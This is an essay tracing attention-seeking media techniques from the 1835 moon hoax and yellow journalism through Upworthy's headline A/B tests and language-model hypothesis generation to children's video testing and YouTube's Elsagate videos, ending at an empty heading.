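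The Sun's most famous story was invented. On 21 August 1835 the paper advertised a coming feature that it said came from an Edinburgh publication. Four days later it began a series of six articles about Sir John Herschel, a real and eminent astronomer then working at the Cape of Good Hope. The articles claimed that Herschel had seen animals on the moon through a new telescope, and later instalments added people with bat-like wings. The Sun never retracted the series, which historians usually attribute to Richard Adams Locke, who worked for the paper.

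The hoax's advance notice gave readers something to wait for, and its instalments gave them a reason to buy the next issue. Herschel's name made the story credible, and he was too far away to deny it quickly. In 1844 the same newspaper printed Edgar Allan Poe's false report that a balloon had crossed the Atlantic in 75 hours, and retracted it two days later. Its editors apparently did not think the 1835 hoax had hurt the business.

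### Pulitzer and Hearst

Joseph Pulitzer worked in St. Louis before buying the New York World. William Randolph Hearst took over the San Francisco Examiner in 1887 and later bought the New York Morning Journal to compete with Pulitzer. EBSCO's *Hearst-Pulitzer Circulation War* describes how both men filled their papers with illustrations, scandal and dramatic stories. They also sought readers other publishers had neglected, including women, immigrants and labourers. Pictures and large type presumably helped the papers reach people who read little English.

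*Breaking the News* (2015), a study of online headlines, dates large front-page headlines to the late 19th century, when competition between newspapers increased. In February 1898 the American battleship Maine blew up in Havana harbour, in the Spanish colony of Cuba. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Spanish Treachery" and "Who Destroyed the Maine? $50,000 Reward". The second headline combines an accusation, a mystery and a prize, and anyone who wanted the answer had to buy another paper. When the United States declared war on Spain that April, Hearst's Journal announced it in giant type, which National Geographic (2019) reproduces.

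Both publishers judged success by circulation, which doesn't show which story sold an issue. In the 1890s the Journal offered crime, pictures, comics and a lower price than the World at the same time, and Pulitzer responded by cutting his price to a penny. Casinos also had difficulty isolating the effect of virtual reels.

Copying a rival was quicker than working out independently what attracted readers. Hearst hired Richard Outcault away from Pulitzer's World, where he drew a popular comic about a slum child known as the Yellow Kid. Pulitzer had another artist continue the character, so it ran in both men's papers, and the comic probably gave "yellow journalism" its name.

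### How far the yellow press reached

Many accounts, including EBSCO's, say that this coverage helped to build public support for the war with Spain, and popular versions say Hearst started it. W. Joseph Campbell, a professor of communication at American University, has spent years disputing the popular versions. He finds no mechanism by which newspaper content could have turned into war policy. Officials in President William McKinley's administration took no direction from Hearst's papers, and Campbell calls the yellow press "a negligible factor". Newspapers in small towns and rural America often mocked, condemned or ignored the New York reports.

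The best-known evidence that yellow journalism caused the Spanish-American War is a telegram. An artist in Cuba supposedly cabled Hearst that there would be no war, and Hearst supposedly replied that if the artist supplied the pictures, he would supply the war. Campbell considers it very unlikely that Hearst sent that reply. The story attributes a complicated event to one man. In *Yellow Journalism Did Not Cause the Spanish-American War* (2019), Campbell says he thinks the larger myth survives partly because it makes "a delicious tale" and partly because it reinforces the idea that the media at their worst are all-powerful.

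Campbell's argument is consistent with the circulation war, in which people did buy the papers in huge numbers. But buying a paper for its headline is different from believing it, and a long way from changing a government's decisions. His case is strongest on those decisions, because he can look for traces of the press in them. It is much harder to find out what individual readers in New York made of "Spanish Treachery."

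### What later tabloids looked for in a murder

The yellow papers' interests later shifted towards crime, scandal and celebrity gossip, which became the staple of the tabloids. In Britain, Anna Gekoski, a former tabloid journalist who became a forensic psychologist, worked with Jacqueline Gray and Joanna Adler to question ten journalists who had spent an average of 15 years on such papers. Press Gazette reports their picture of the "perfect" tabloid murder. It has one or more of five features:

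- an "ideal" victim, such as a child, a celebrity or an attractive, white, middle-class woman
- something unusual or novel
- a killer still at large
- extreme brutality
- a serial killer

The list is a rare case of journalists explaining how they choose stories. A story about a killer at large can also continue the next day, as the moon series did. But the journalists were describing what gets into the paper, which isn't necessarily what sells best. Editors who all believe that readers want a certain kind of victim will keep printing stories about that kind, and will seldom find out whether another would have sold as well.

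### Three centuries of front pages

The psychologists Hank Davis and Lyndsay McLeod looked for common themes in such stories over a much longer period. For a study published in 2003, they examined hundreds of sensational front-page stories from eight countries, printed between 1701 and 2001. Vedantam (2008) reports in *Why Fluff-Over-Substance Makes Perfect Evolutionary Sense* that Davis concluded the themes were the same across the centuries and in places as different as the United States, Bangladesh, Canada and Mauritius. One of his examples is a 1735 report in the Boston Evening Post that a bride had given birth before her wedding ceremony was over.

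The psychologist Jesse Bering, whose summary appears on the blog Bakadesuyo, lists the main themes of sensational news as altruism, reputation, cheaters, violence, sex and the treatment of offspring. Olson (2008) instead reports in *The Science of Journalism?* that death, injury, robbery and murder dominated in every period.

Davis explains the pattern through evolution. People who lived in small groups did better if they knew who was trustworthy, who was sexually available and who posed a threat, and he thinks modern readers still respond to such information about strangers. On his account, stories about animal attacks and tainted food appeal to readers because such information once helped people survive.

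The study is good evidence that editors have printed these themes for a very long time, which a claim of rediscovery requires, but it is weaker evidence about what interested readers. Vedantam writes that the front-page stories were "presumably" the ones that interested readers, and the conclusion about human nature depends on that assumption. Nobody can compare the stories that editors chose with those they rejected. Because Davis and McLeod began with sensational stories, they could show what sensational news consists of, but not how much of the news was sensational.

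The eight countries are also less independent than they look. All four that Vedantam names were once under British rule, so their editors could have inherited British newspaper habits. Canada had no newspaper until 1752, so the evidence for the earliest decades must come from fewer countries. The themes are also broad, since altruism, reputation, cheating, violence, sex and children would cover most novels.

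Evidence from television strengthens the geographical claim. In *Presentation and impact of market-driven journalism on sensationalism in global TV news*, Wang (2012) found that crime, accidents and disasters were the main subjects of sensational news across 14 countries. Sensational news was more common where news organisations faced more competition. But countries with a mix of public and commercial channels broadcast more of it than countries with a commercial system, so private ownership alone doesn't explain the differences.

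Such coverage also changes within a single newspaper. *If it bleeds, it leads?* (2015) describes how The New Zealand Herald, the country's largest paper, gave death more prominence over four decades. A murder or accident that might once have appeared on page five or seven now often fills the front page. A fixed human taste cannot by itself explain so large a change, so editors' choices, the market or readers' circumstances must have changed.

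### How the body responds to bad news

Some scholars blamed negative news on journalists, whom they saw as angry and sceptical. Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, thought this could not easily explain why news is negative around the world, and tested audiences' reactions to news instead.

They recruited 1,156 people in 17 countries on six continents. To reach beyond students, they signed people up in marketplaces in Ghana and set up equipment in a shed on a construction site in India. Each person watched seven BBC World News reports in random order while sensors recorded heart rate and skin conductance. The British Psychological Society says five of the reports were international and two were local, one of them positive and the other negative. The positive reports included one about gorillas returning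 to the wild and, for New Zealanders, one about a group that teaches dogs to drive. One negative report covered a UN war crimes investigation.

On average, people's skin conductance and heart rate variability were higher during the negative reports, which the researchers took as signs of greater arousal and attention. The Institute for Social Research at the University of Michigan notes that the difference was not statistically significant in every country. It also varied widely between individuals, and about two people in five showed no bias or a bias towards positive news, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why does so much news seem negative?* (2019). Each person saw only seven clips, so the experiment may have missed a negative bias in some of these people and wrongly found one in some of the others.

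The average result is hard to attribute to American journalism or American students. But all 17 countries have had sensational news for generations, so the experiment can't show whether the reaction is inborn or learned from watching the news. It also couldn't show that bad news keeps people watching, because the researchers chose the clips. A strong bodily reaction to bad news, like one to a near miss on a slot machine, doesn't establish that people stay longer.

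In a Dutch experiment that Olson describes, volunteers liked sensational television stories less once the stories passed a certain emotional intensity, though they might still have kept watching. LSE's *Why do we pay more attention to negative news* (2015) cites research in which people who said they would like more positive news still selected mostly negative stories online. One would expect an attention exploit to produce this gap between what people want and what they pick, though stated preferences are an imperfect guide to what they want. Randomised tests of negative words in headlines measure people's choices more directly.

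In *A Model of Attentiveness to Outlying News*, Lamberson and Soroka (2024) argue that people attend to information far from what they expect, and that bad news draws more attention because it is usually further from expectations, not because it is bad. They explored the idea with simulations and with data on the American economy, news coverage of it and the public's expectations. If they are right, the bias toward bad news should shift as expectations do. After a year of factory closures, for example, a factory opening might be the bigger story. An editor who follows this rule has to keep track of what readers currently expect rather than assume that violent news always sells.

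### Devices on record by 1900

Publishers had used every device in the table by 1900. The examples are documented uses, probably not the first ones. They show that a device was known, but not whether it worked. A later technique could share a theme with one of them and still be new in its form or in how it is matched to readers. Publishers offered every buyer the same paper, so their records contain no precedent for choosing a different murder story for each reader. But anyone who credits software with discovering that murder, scandal or attacks on opponents, including the hostility common in social feeds, hold attention would need to account for these earlier examples.

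| Device | Documented example |
|---|---|
| Freaks and wonders, with a picture | The monster pamphlet of 1523 |
| Attacks on opponents | The same pamphlet's treatment of monks and the pope |
| Murder, with a villain and a motive | Pamphlets and ballads of the 17th century |
| Moral condemnation attached to a crime | Catholic and Protestant murder pamphlets |
| Accidents and sudden death | London newspapers of the 18th century |
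| Sexual scandal about strangers | The Boston Evening Post's bride, 1735 |
| Invented news under a trusted name | The Sun's moon hoax, 1835 |
| Advance notice and serial instalments | The same hoax, announced four days ahead and spread over six articles |
| A recurring character | The Yellow Kid, 1890s |
| Giant headlines | Hearst's Journal on the declaration of war, 1898 |
| Fear and anger at a foreign enemy | "Spanish Treachery", 1898 |
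| A question that the headline leaves open, with a prize | "Who Destroyed the Maine? $50,000 Reward", 1898 |

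## Headline testing, from mail-order advertising to language models

Mail-order advertisers were choosing headlines by measured response long before computers. A reader who wanted the goods had to cut a coupon out of the advertisement and post it, so the advertiser could tell which headline had brought in the order. Newspaper publishers in the 1890s could count the copies an issue sold, but they couldn't tell which headline had sold them.

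### Coupons and split runs

The method relied on a code, or key, in each coupon. If one version of an advertisement told readers to write to Department 12 and another to Department 14, a clerk could count the replies to each. In *Scientific Advertising*, the American copywriter Claude Hopkins (1923) wrote that mail-order firms traced their results to a fraction of a penny. They compared headlines, pictures, sizes and arguments by the cost of each reply and each dollar of sales, and Hopkins thought even a 1% saving mattered.

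Keys alone don't make a comparison fair. If one headline runs in March and another in April, the weather or the time of year may explain the difference in responses. A split run, which is an A/B test in print, avoids this problem. The publisher prints both versions in the same issue and alternates them from copy to copy, so two neighbours who buy the same magazine may see different advertisements. According to Wikipedia's article on *Scientific Advertising*, people cite Hopkins's book as the original description of split testing.

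Zettasphere's *100 Great headlines*, a set of notes on classic advertisements, describes an advertiser whose best-performing advertisement was headed "Get Rid of Money Worries" until one with a headline ending "by a wife" drew far more replies. The notes attribute the gain to those three words, which made the advice sound like personal experience. But the rest of the headline had also changed, so comparing the replies couldn't isolate the effect of those words. The notes give no figure for the gain.

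John Caples, another American copywriter, listed four qualities of a good headline in 1932: self-interest, news, curiosity, and the promise of a quick, easy way to do something. He considered self-interest by far the most powerful. Glide Design's *Book Review* notes that Hopkins had already called curiosity "one of the strongest of human incentives". Two of the best-known writers on tested advertising had therefore written about the appeal of curiosity some eighty years before Upworthy became famous for using it.

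### How Upworthy tested a headline

Upworthy was an American website, founded in 2012 to bring large audiences to "stuff that matters". It ran a randomised trial for every article it published. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the process in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, using company records and interviews with seven current and former employees.

1. Writers searched the web for material that they thought could be more popular with better promotion.
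2. They wrote many headlines for it, commonly 25, and kept the most promising. On average, 4.37 headlines per article reached the test, according to Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng's *LOLA* (2024).
3. When somebody opened a page on the site, software chose one version of the headline and picture at random, displayed it as a link to the article, and recorded whether the visitor clicked. The site tested only one article at a time.
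4. Editors watched the counts on a dashboard and stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough. If they disliked the result, they could write new versions and start again.
5. They picked a winner, which then ran across the whole site. Sometimes they overruled the numbers and chose a version that had not performed best.

People therefore proposed every headline, and an editor who could see the click counts made the final choice. The winner then went to social media, where other people and Facebook's ranking software determined how far it spread.

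Upworthy became known for the curiosity gap, a headline style that withholds the key fact so that readers click to find it. In an early success, it retitled a video called "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" as "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and the video drew 17 million views. By the end of 2013, Facebook users were sharing Upworthy's articles more often than those of all mainstream US media combined, and other publishers were adopting the style. In March 2015 co-founder Peter Koechley apologised for having "kind of broke the internet", and in 2016 Facebook changed its ranking to show fewer such headlines.

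The curiosity gap was an old technique. According to Zettasphere's notes, an advertisement in women's magazines headed "The Child Who Won the Hearts of All" was highly profitable, judging by its keyed returns. Readers had to go past the headline to learn who the child was and what was for sale. Newspapers had also used open questions to sell copies, as with the prize offered over the sinking of the Maine. Later publishers may not have learned the technique from these examples. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) traces the modern style to psychological theories in which people feel curious when they notice a gap in what they know.

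Upworthy changed what counted as success in a headline test. A mail-order advertisement had to bring in money, so Hopkins counted a headline as a failure if it attracted curious people who then bought nothing. Upworthy counted a click as a success even if the reader disliked the article and closed it. This may be one reason why Caples ranked curiosity below self-interest and Upworthy relied on it so heavily.

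### A small test, worked through

Suppose Upworthy had tested three headlines for a story about a library that lends tools. All the headlines and numbers here are invented.

| Headline | Viewers | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town Library Opens a Tool-Lending Room | 3,000 | 30 | 1.0% |
| This Library Lends Something You'd Never Expect | 3,000 | 42 | 1.4% |
| A Librarian Had an Idea, and Her Neighbours Love It | 3,000 | 33 | 1.1% |

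The vague second headline drew 40% more clicks than the plain first one, but chance could explain the difference. If all three headlines were equally good, the best and worst would still differ by 12 or more clicks about one time in three. An editor would need about 12,000 viewers per headline to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between click rates of 1.0% and 1.4%, with the usual one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm. Stopping the test as soon as one headline pulls ahead makes false alarms more common.

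The editor loses little by running the second headline anyway, since she has to run one and it is her best guess. The danger is that she will draw a lesson from it, such as "our readers like mystery", and apply that lesson to the next hundred stories.

Upworthy's real tests were about this size. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, worked with 3,603 of them and found a median of 3,178 viewers per version. Many of the winning versions probably won by chance, and pooling thousands of tests makes it easier to find patterns in what readers respond to.

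### Negative words

The company that merged with Upworthy in 2017 gave its test records to researchers. Matias and colleagues' archive covers 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015, with 150,817 versions, 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks.

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used it to test whether negative news gets more clicks online. They registered their hypotheses before they received the main data. They counted positive and negative words in 53,699 headlines from 12,448 tests and compared headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word would lift it to about 1.42%, or roughly one more click for every 3,000 viewers.

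Reliably detecting the effect of negative words on clicks would take about two million viewers per headline, so no editor could have learned of it from a single test on the dashboard. Upworthy's writers used slightly more positive words than negative ones. Robertson and colleagues could see the effect because they had 205 million views to work with. The idea was already familiar from the newsroom phrase "if it bleeds, it leads", which they quote at the start.

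The effect is also small compared with everything else that varies between headlines. In one test, about a girl's reaction to cartoon children, the most popular headline drew clicks from 1.10% of viewers and the least popular from 0.66%, though each contained exactly one negative word ("crushed" and "troubling"). Counting positive and negative words is also a crude method. In a headline that called a question "kind of important", the software counted "kind" as a positive word.

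Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, reported that 7,004 of the archive's tests, or 22%, were probably not properly randomised. Between June 2013 and January 2014, the site chose headlines at random, but a cache, which stores copies of pages so that they load faster, seems to have served one version to everybody for a while before switching to another. The headlines in a test were therefore shown at different times, which is the same problem as running one advertisement in March and another in April. Matias and colleagues advise researchers to leave these tests out. Robertson and colleagues published more than a year before the correction, so their sample probably includes some of them. There is no obvious reason why the fault would have favoured negative words, but a reanalysis without those tests would show whether it did.

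### When a headline withholds too much

Researchers had disagreed for years about whether curiosity headlines work. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine results from earlier experiments. The style put readers off in three and attracted them in two, and in the other four the effect couldn't be distinguished from chance. They suspected that the style could do either, depending on how much the headline gave away. Readers may not care about a missing fact if they know nothing about the subject, and they have no reason to click if the headline has told them everything.

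To test this, they scored headlines for concreteness, meaning how easily a reader can picture what the words refer to. They took word ratings from an existing dictionary, which rates "tomato" at 5 and "idea" at 1.62, gave names of people, places and organisations the top score, and averaged the scores across each headline. People who rated 320 headlines by hand broadly agreed with the computed scores (a correlation of 0.61).

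They then analysed 8,977 tests in which the picture stayed the same. More concrete headlines did better when the headlines in a test were vague on average, but vaguer ones did better when the headlines were concrete on average. Their model predicts click rates of 0.91% for a more concrete headline and 0.86% for a less concrete one at the vague extreme, compared with 1.06% and 1.17% at the concrete extreme.

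About 9% of the tests were in the range where extra detail helped, and about 51% in the range where it hurt. So if clicks are the goal, Upworthy, which was notorious for withholding facts, apparently gave too much detail more often than too little. This may be peculiar to its readers, many of whom presumably came because they liked headlines that withheld facts. The analysis also covers only headlines that writers thought worth testing.

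The result refines the idea of the curiosity gap by showing that its effect depends on how much information a headline withholds. Under the patent examiners' rule, finding the best setting of a known variable is routine unless it produces a different kind of result. Withholding too much does turn a gain into a loss, which is more interesting than a larger gain, but psychologists who study curiosity had already predicted this reversal.

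These results, like those for Google's link colours, concern only clicks, so they can't establish that any of these styles is an attention exploit. MSI's *Optimizing Marketing Content*, a research summary for marketers, adds that A/B tests show what works but not why.

### Explanations that software proposed

Robertson and colleagues started with a hypothesis and tested it. Several teams have since tried the opposite order, using software to analyze thousands of headline tests and generate hypotheses about why the winning headlines did better. Because humans had written all the headlines, the software could not invent a technique in these studies, but it could identify one that nobody had described.

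Batista and Ross (2024), in *Words That Work*, combined language models, machine learning and psychology experiments to generate hypotheses from the Upworthy headlines. They then tested some of these hypotheses on 1,600 other A/B tests and more than 5,000 social media posts. Describing physical reactions raised engagement, while focusing on the good side of human behaviour lowered it. Mentioning videos or other multimedia significantly raised engagement in one dataset and significantly lowered it in the other.

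In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a system that first converts each headline into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and trains a small neural network to describe those numbers with a few features at a time. It then picks the features that best predict which of two headlines for the same article got more clicks. Finally, a language model compares headlines in which a feature is strong with others in which it is weak, and briefly describes the difference.

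The system proposed 20 descriptions. The researchers tested them on about 4,400 held-out pairs of headlines, and 15 were still statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Three rival systems each had between one and five significant descriptions after the same correction. The table lists some of the 15, with the difference in how often headlines that fit each description won.

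| What the headline does | Difference in winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mentions a situation that causes discomfort or embarrassment | +16 |
| Mentions surprise, shock or being unprepared | +16 |
| Follows a woman's personal journey | +14 |
| Mentions politicians or government | −10 |
| Asks the reader a question | −12 |
| Mentions environmental problems | −15 |
| Describes something that helps a community | −16 |

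Together, the 20 descriptions distinguish winners from losers with a score of 0.69, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Batista and Ross's five hypotheses score 0.59 on the same headlines, and adding the 15 new ones raises this to 0.70, so the new descriptions add information. However, the held-out headlines came from the same website, and a description can predict results because the feature it describes tends to occur alongside the actual cause. For example, headlines about politicians may lose because they are dull, in which case a scandalous one might do well.

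Much of the list would have looked familiar to an editor in 1900. Embarrassment and shock sold newspapers, and "by a wife" had already offered readers a woman's own story. Movva and colleagues claim novelty relative to earlier academic studies of the same data. For example, they rightly regard "situations that evoke discomfort" as more specific than Robertson's negative words. The proposals are therefore new to the research literature, which had been studying these headlines for only a few years, but copywriters had used similar appeals for a century.

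Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, went further in checking both novelty and effect. In their system, one language model proposes a hypothesis, another designs a statistical test for it, and the first revises the hypothesis in light of the result. The revision is meant to catch false leads, such as earlier systems' conclusion that saying "I ask unanimous consent" marks a speaker in Congress as a Republican. The phrase was actually associated with whichever party held the majority, and the pattern reversed in other sessions.

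Professors with 5 to 20 years of experience reviewed 25 of the system's hypotheses about what makes an online argument persuasive, and rated 88% of them moderately or strongly novel. One hypothesis, which might be less novel to salespeople, was that people are easier to persuade when an argument makes them feel they have more choices.

The team also ran a live A/B test with a large consumer brand, using the system's hypotheses about what makes people sign up through a form. Signups rose by 344%. This is the strongest evidence so far that such a system can produce ideas that work outside the data it learned from. But the test concerned forms, not headlines, and a gain that large can come from a weak starting point as well as from a strong idea.

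### Would a copywriter have known?

Experienced journalists can misjudge what readers respond to. Harvard Magazine's *Simple Headlines Are Better* (2024) describes research in which readers engaged more with simple headlines than with complex ones, but journalists did not, and remembered both kinds equally well. A journalist who relied on her own reactions would have missed the effect, even though plain writing is long-standing advice in journalism.

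Language models allow a rough test of what general advice would predict, since their training text presumably includes a good deal about headlines. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) asked models to pick the winner in 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines whose click rates clearly differed, excluding the badly randomised period. Without any click data, a small model chose correctly 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, and Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, 72.1%. After training on click records from earlier Upworthy tests, the small model reached 86.5%.

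The small model therefore learned something from the click records that the strong one didn't predict from general knowledge. That may have been the tastes of one website's audience in 2013 and 2014, which would be novelty in fit at most. Even after training, it picked the best headline in a test only 46% of the time. Jung and An also tried to predict how long people would watch short videos, which is closer to measuring held attention than clicks are. From the text alone, no model did much better than chance.

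The most promising candidate for a surprising finding is that questions make headlines less effective. Zettasphere's notes point out that many classic advertising headlines are questions, and that questions excite curiosity. Before Jung and An trained it, the small model also favored headlines with question marks, but real readers clicked on them less. Questions also did worse according to Movva and colleagues' system and two of its three rivals. In one of Jung and An's examples, 0.27% of viewers clicked on "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" and 1.20% clicked on "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree", which is not a question but leaves out the superhero's name.

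That still isn't a new way to hold attention, because the software's tests showed that a familiar device, the question, worked badly on one site, and the headline that beat it used an older device. The old collections list advertisements that succeeded but don't show how the same advertisements would have done with a statement instead of a question, so the advice to use questions may never have been well tested. Readers in 2014 may also have grown tired of questions that earlier readers enjoyed.

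Ludwig and Mullainathan, in *Machine learning as a tool for hypothesis generation*, set a stricter standard, claiming that their procedure produced hypotheses that even experts didn't know tacitly. They suggest applying it to headlines, but their own results concern faces. Movva and colleagues compared their proposals with published studies, and Sengupta and colleagues asked professors, so neither result shows that a proposal was new to copywriters. Researchers could check this directly and cheaply by mixing the software's 15 successful descriptions with the five that failed, asking working headline writers which would raise clicks, and recording their answers before revealing the results. Any description that most of the writers rejected but that held up in new tests might be a discovery.

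## Children's video, from Sesame Street to YouTube

Clicks on a headline measure how many people open an article, but not whether they keep reading. The makers of *Sesame Street*, an American television programme for children aged three to five, wanted to know whether viewers kept watching from moment to moment. Children that young can't fill in a questionnaire, so researchers watched their eyes to see whether they were looking at the screen.

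### A slide projector beside the television

Joan Ganz Cooney, a television producer, planned *Sesame Street* largely for poor children who were starting school behind their classmates. Watching was voluntary, so the programme had to compete with cartoons and comedies on other channels. Edward Palmer, director of research at Cooney's organisation, the Children's Television Workshop, therefore used a test called the distractor. *Guidelines for Better Children's Television Programming* (Horne, 1973), a dissertation by one of the Workshop's producers, describes the procedure.

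1. A researcher seated one child three or four feet from a television that played a black-and-white recording of the programme.
2. A second screen of about the same size stood at an angle of 45 degrees and showed colour slides, with a new one every 7.5 seconds.
3. The child could move around the room, while the researcher kept a continuous record of when the child's eyes were on the television.
4. For the next child, the projector started at a different slide. Otherwise every child might have seen a rainbow during the same joke, and the researchers could have blamed the joke for a loss of attention that the rainbow had caused.
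5. The researchers combined the records into a graph of attention across the whole programme and went through it with the producers.

Before the first broadcast, the researchers tried the method on more than thirty existing films and programmes. The pop comedy *The Monkees* scored 0.91, where 1 would mean that every child watched throughout. *Misterogers*, a much quieter children's programme, scored 0.65, and the film *Two Knots* scored 0.44. Animation generally did well and scenes of adults talking did badly. The scores did not explain why children watched or looked away, so researchers also observed small groups of children and noted what they said and did.

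The best-known change came from a trial in July 1969, when the Workshop broadcast five pilot episodes to 70 homes in Philadelphia. The pilots kept Jim Henson's puppets, the Muppets, apart from the human actors on the street because educators feared that children would confuse fantasy with reality (NPR Illinois, 2009). But the children loved the Muppets and found the street scenes dull, according to The Inquirer's *The first episodes of ‘Sesame Street’ were tested on city preschoolers* (2026). The producers then put Big Bird and Oscar the Grouch on the street with the actors, against the educators' advice.

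The Inquirer credits the preschoolers and doesn't mention the slide projector, so the distractor may have played only a supporting part in that decision. Horne's distractor scores for a later episode are consistent with the decision. Two segments with Muppets and actors together averaged 84 out of 100, while scenes of an actor introducing the letter V scored 58 and 65. Yet two scenes of an actor singing with children scored 89 and 92, so people could hold an audience without Muppets if they did more than talk. Palmer similarly told Time, "Nothing loses them faster than an adult full-face on the screen just talking."

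The Workshop treated attention as a condition for teaching. It set measurable goals, such as counting to ten, and the Educational Testing Service, an outside body, assessed what children had learned in the first two seasons. Producers also overruled the attention scores at times. Liukas writes in *How to get to Sesame Street* that episodes aired only if they scored above 90%, but that is hard to reconcile with the episode above, in which most types of segment averaged between 77 and 84.

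### Moonbug's Distractatron

Moonbug Entertainment, a London company, produces *CoComelon*, a cartoon that sets nursery rhymes in the home of a baby called JJ. *The Fordham Ram*, a student newspaper, reports that Moonbug shows episodes to toddlers on a large screen beside a smaller one called the Distractatron. The small screen plays a loop of adults doing household tasks, and staff note when a child looks away from the cartoon to watch it.

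Moonbug's test looks inherited from children's television, though the company uses it for a different purpose. Both versions use two screens and a very young viewer, and they have nearly the same name, which is hard to explain as coincidence.

| | *Sesame Street*, from the late 1960s | *CoComelon*, as reported in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prepare children for school | Build popular shows into bigger ones |
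| Competing screen | A new colour slide every 7.5 seconds | A loop of household scenes |
| Measure | Whether the child's eyes are on the programme | When the child looks away from it |
| Other evidence | Tests of understanding and learning | YouTube's viewing data |

Time reported that Moonbug searches YouTube for children's shows that are already popular, buys them and uses the site's data to develop them. Moonbug therefore uses the Distractatron to refine shows that already have viewers, whereas the Workshop was testing ideas before it had an audience. The attention scores from the two tests wouldn't be comparable either, since a child may find a man folding towels much easier to ignore than a stream of new colour pictures.

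Shots in *CoComelon* typically change every one to three seconds, according to The New Yorker's *Screen Grab* (2024). Critics object to the speed, and Moonbug has since adopted learning principles for everything it makes. In *Cocomelon Aims to Debunk ‘Addicting’ Concerns With Learning Principles*, a company spokesperson conceded that earlier episodes had lacked consistency.

It is hard to say whether *CoComelon* is an attention exploit, because a two-year-old has no considered view of how she should spend her time, so her parents' judgement has to stand in for hers. The Fordham Ram quotes one parent who said a daughter had stopped playing and just stared at the television, waiting for the show to come on. Stories like that can't separate the effect of the editing from that of the songs or the colours. Moonbug could do so by showing some toddlers an episode as it is and others the same episode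 with slower cuts.

### Finger families and wrong heads

Much of the children's video on YouTube was not tested in such a laboratory. The writer and artist James Bridle, who later built a working distractor for an exhibition in Zurich, drew attention to these videos in November 2017 with *Something Is Wrong On the Internet* (Bridle, 2017). It began with videos that were odd but harmless. One popular kind showed a pair of hands unwrapping chocolate eggs with toys inside. Another paired familiar characters with the "Finger Family" nursery rhyme, and Bridle reported at least 17 million versions of it.

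Other videos combined several of these formats. One had a title that began "Wrong Heads Disney Wrong Ears Wrong Legs" and went on to list learning colours, the Finger Family and nursery rhymes. In it, mismatched heads and bodies of characters from Disney's *Aladdin* drift about while the rhyme plays. Agnes, a little girl from a different film, cries when a head doesn't fit its body and cheers when it does. The channel had made many more videos like it with other characters.

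Some videos were much nastier. In an imitation of a *Peppa Pig* cartoon about a visit to the dentist, the dentist more or less tortures Peppa, who then turns into a series of Iron Man robots and performs a dance from a video about learning colours. The press had already begun to report on such material, often calling it Elsagate after Elsa, the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*, who appeared in many of the videos.

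Bridle suspected that software had assembled a good deal of this from stock animation, soundtracks and lists of keywords, but admitted that it was impossible to tell how much. Anybody can paste keywords into a title, so a long one is weak evidence of automation. But it is good evidence that the uploader was writing for YouTube's search and recommendation software, which used titles to match videos to one another. A toddler can't read "Wrong Ears Wrong Legs", and few parents would search for it.

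### How the makers and the recommender fed each other

Bridle's account suggests a loop with four stages.

1. A video catches on, perhaps because it makes children laugh or perhaps by luck.
2. The software offers similar videos in search results, in the sidebar and through autoplay. Small children tap what they see, or watch whatever starts next, and often watch it again.
3. Each view can earn advertising income, so other uploaders copy the format. They add the names of other popular characters and formats to their titles, and often put those characters into the videos too.
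4. Some of the combinations attract views, which tells uploaders what to copy next.

Cheap production keeps the loop going even when most videos fail. A hypothetical channel that posts 1,000 videos with 2,000 views each gets two million views in total, as many as a single hit, without having to work out what makes a hit. The *Aladdin* video came from a channel with 170 subscribers, but Bridle found thousands of channels like it.

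View counts were also a poor guide to what children enjoyed. Bridle says bots produced some of the views, and a toddler who can't work the controls will leave the next video running whether she likes it or not. Uploaders copied formats that had high counts, regardless of what had caused the views.

Professional companies adapted as well. Bounce Patrol, an Australian group with human performers and almost two million subscribers, released about one video a week, many of them versions of the Finger Family song with different animals or superheroes. Bridle remarked that even human producers now have to end up "impersonating the machine".

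### How often a child would meet one

Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, tried to measure the problem. They collected videos from searches linked to Elsagate and from ordinary searches for children's cartoons, then followed YouTube's recommendations from each one. Annotators labelled 4,797 of the videos, counting one as disturbing if it was aimed at children under six but contained, for example, sexual hints, horror sound effects or frightening injections. This category is broader than torture at the dentist's, and the annotators agreed only moderately.

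The researchers then trained software on these labels. It classified 1.1% of 233,337 Elsagate-related videos as inappropriate, and 0.5% of 154,957 videos from the other children's searches.

To see how easily a child might reach an inappropriate video, they simulated a toddler who picks a random search result and then clicks on random recommendations, ten times in all. Of the walks that began with searches for the Elsagate characters, stripped of any inappropriate words, 3.5% included at least one inappropriate video, compared with 1.3% for other children's searches. Most of these videos appeared at the very start of a walk. This suggests that a search for Peppa Pig could lead almost straight to an imitation, which doesn't fit the popular picture of a child drifting gradually from nursery rhymes into horror.

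Real exposure could have been lower or higher, because toddlers don't click at random and YouTube adjusts its recommendations to each viewer. The software also missed some disturbing videos. When the researchers checked 300 videos that it had passed as appropriate during the walks, 1.6% of them, or about five, were disturbing. If that rate held throughout and such videos were evenly spread, about 15% of ten-video walks would include one. Five videos are too few for a firm estimate, but they suggest that 3.5% was too low.

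### YouTube's response, and the years since

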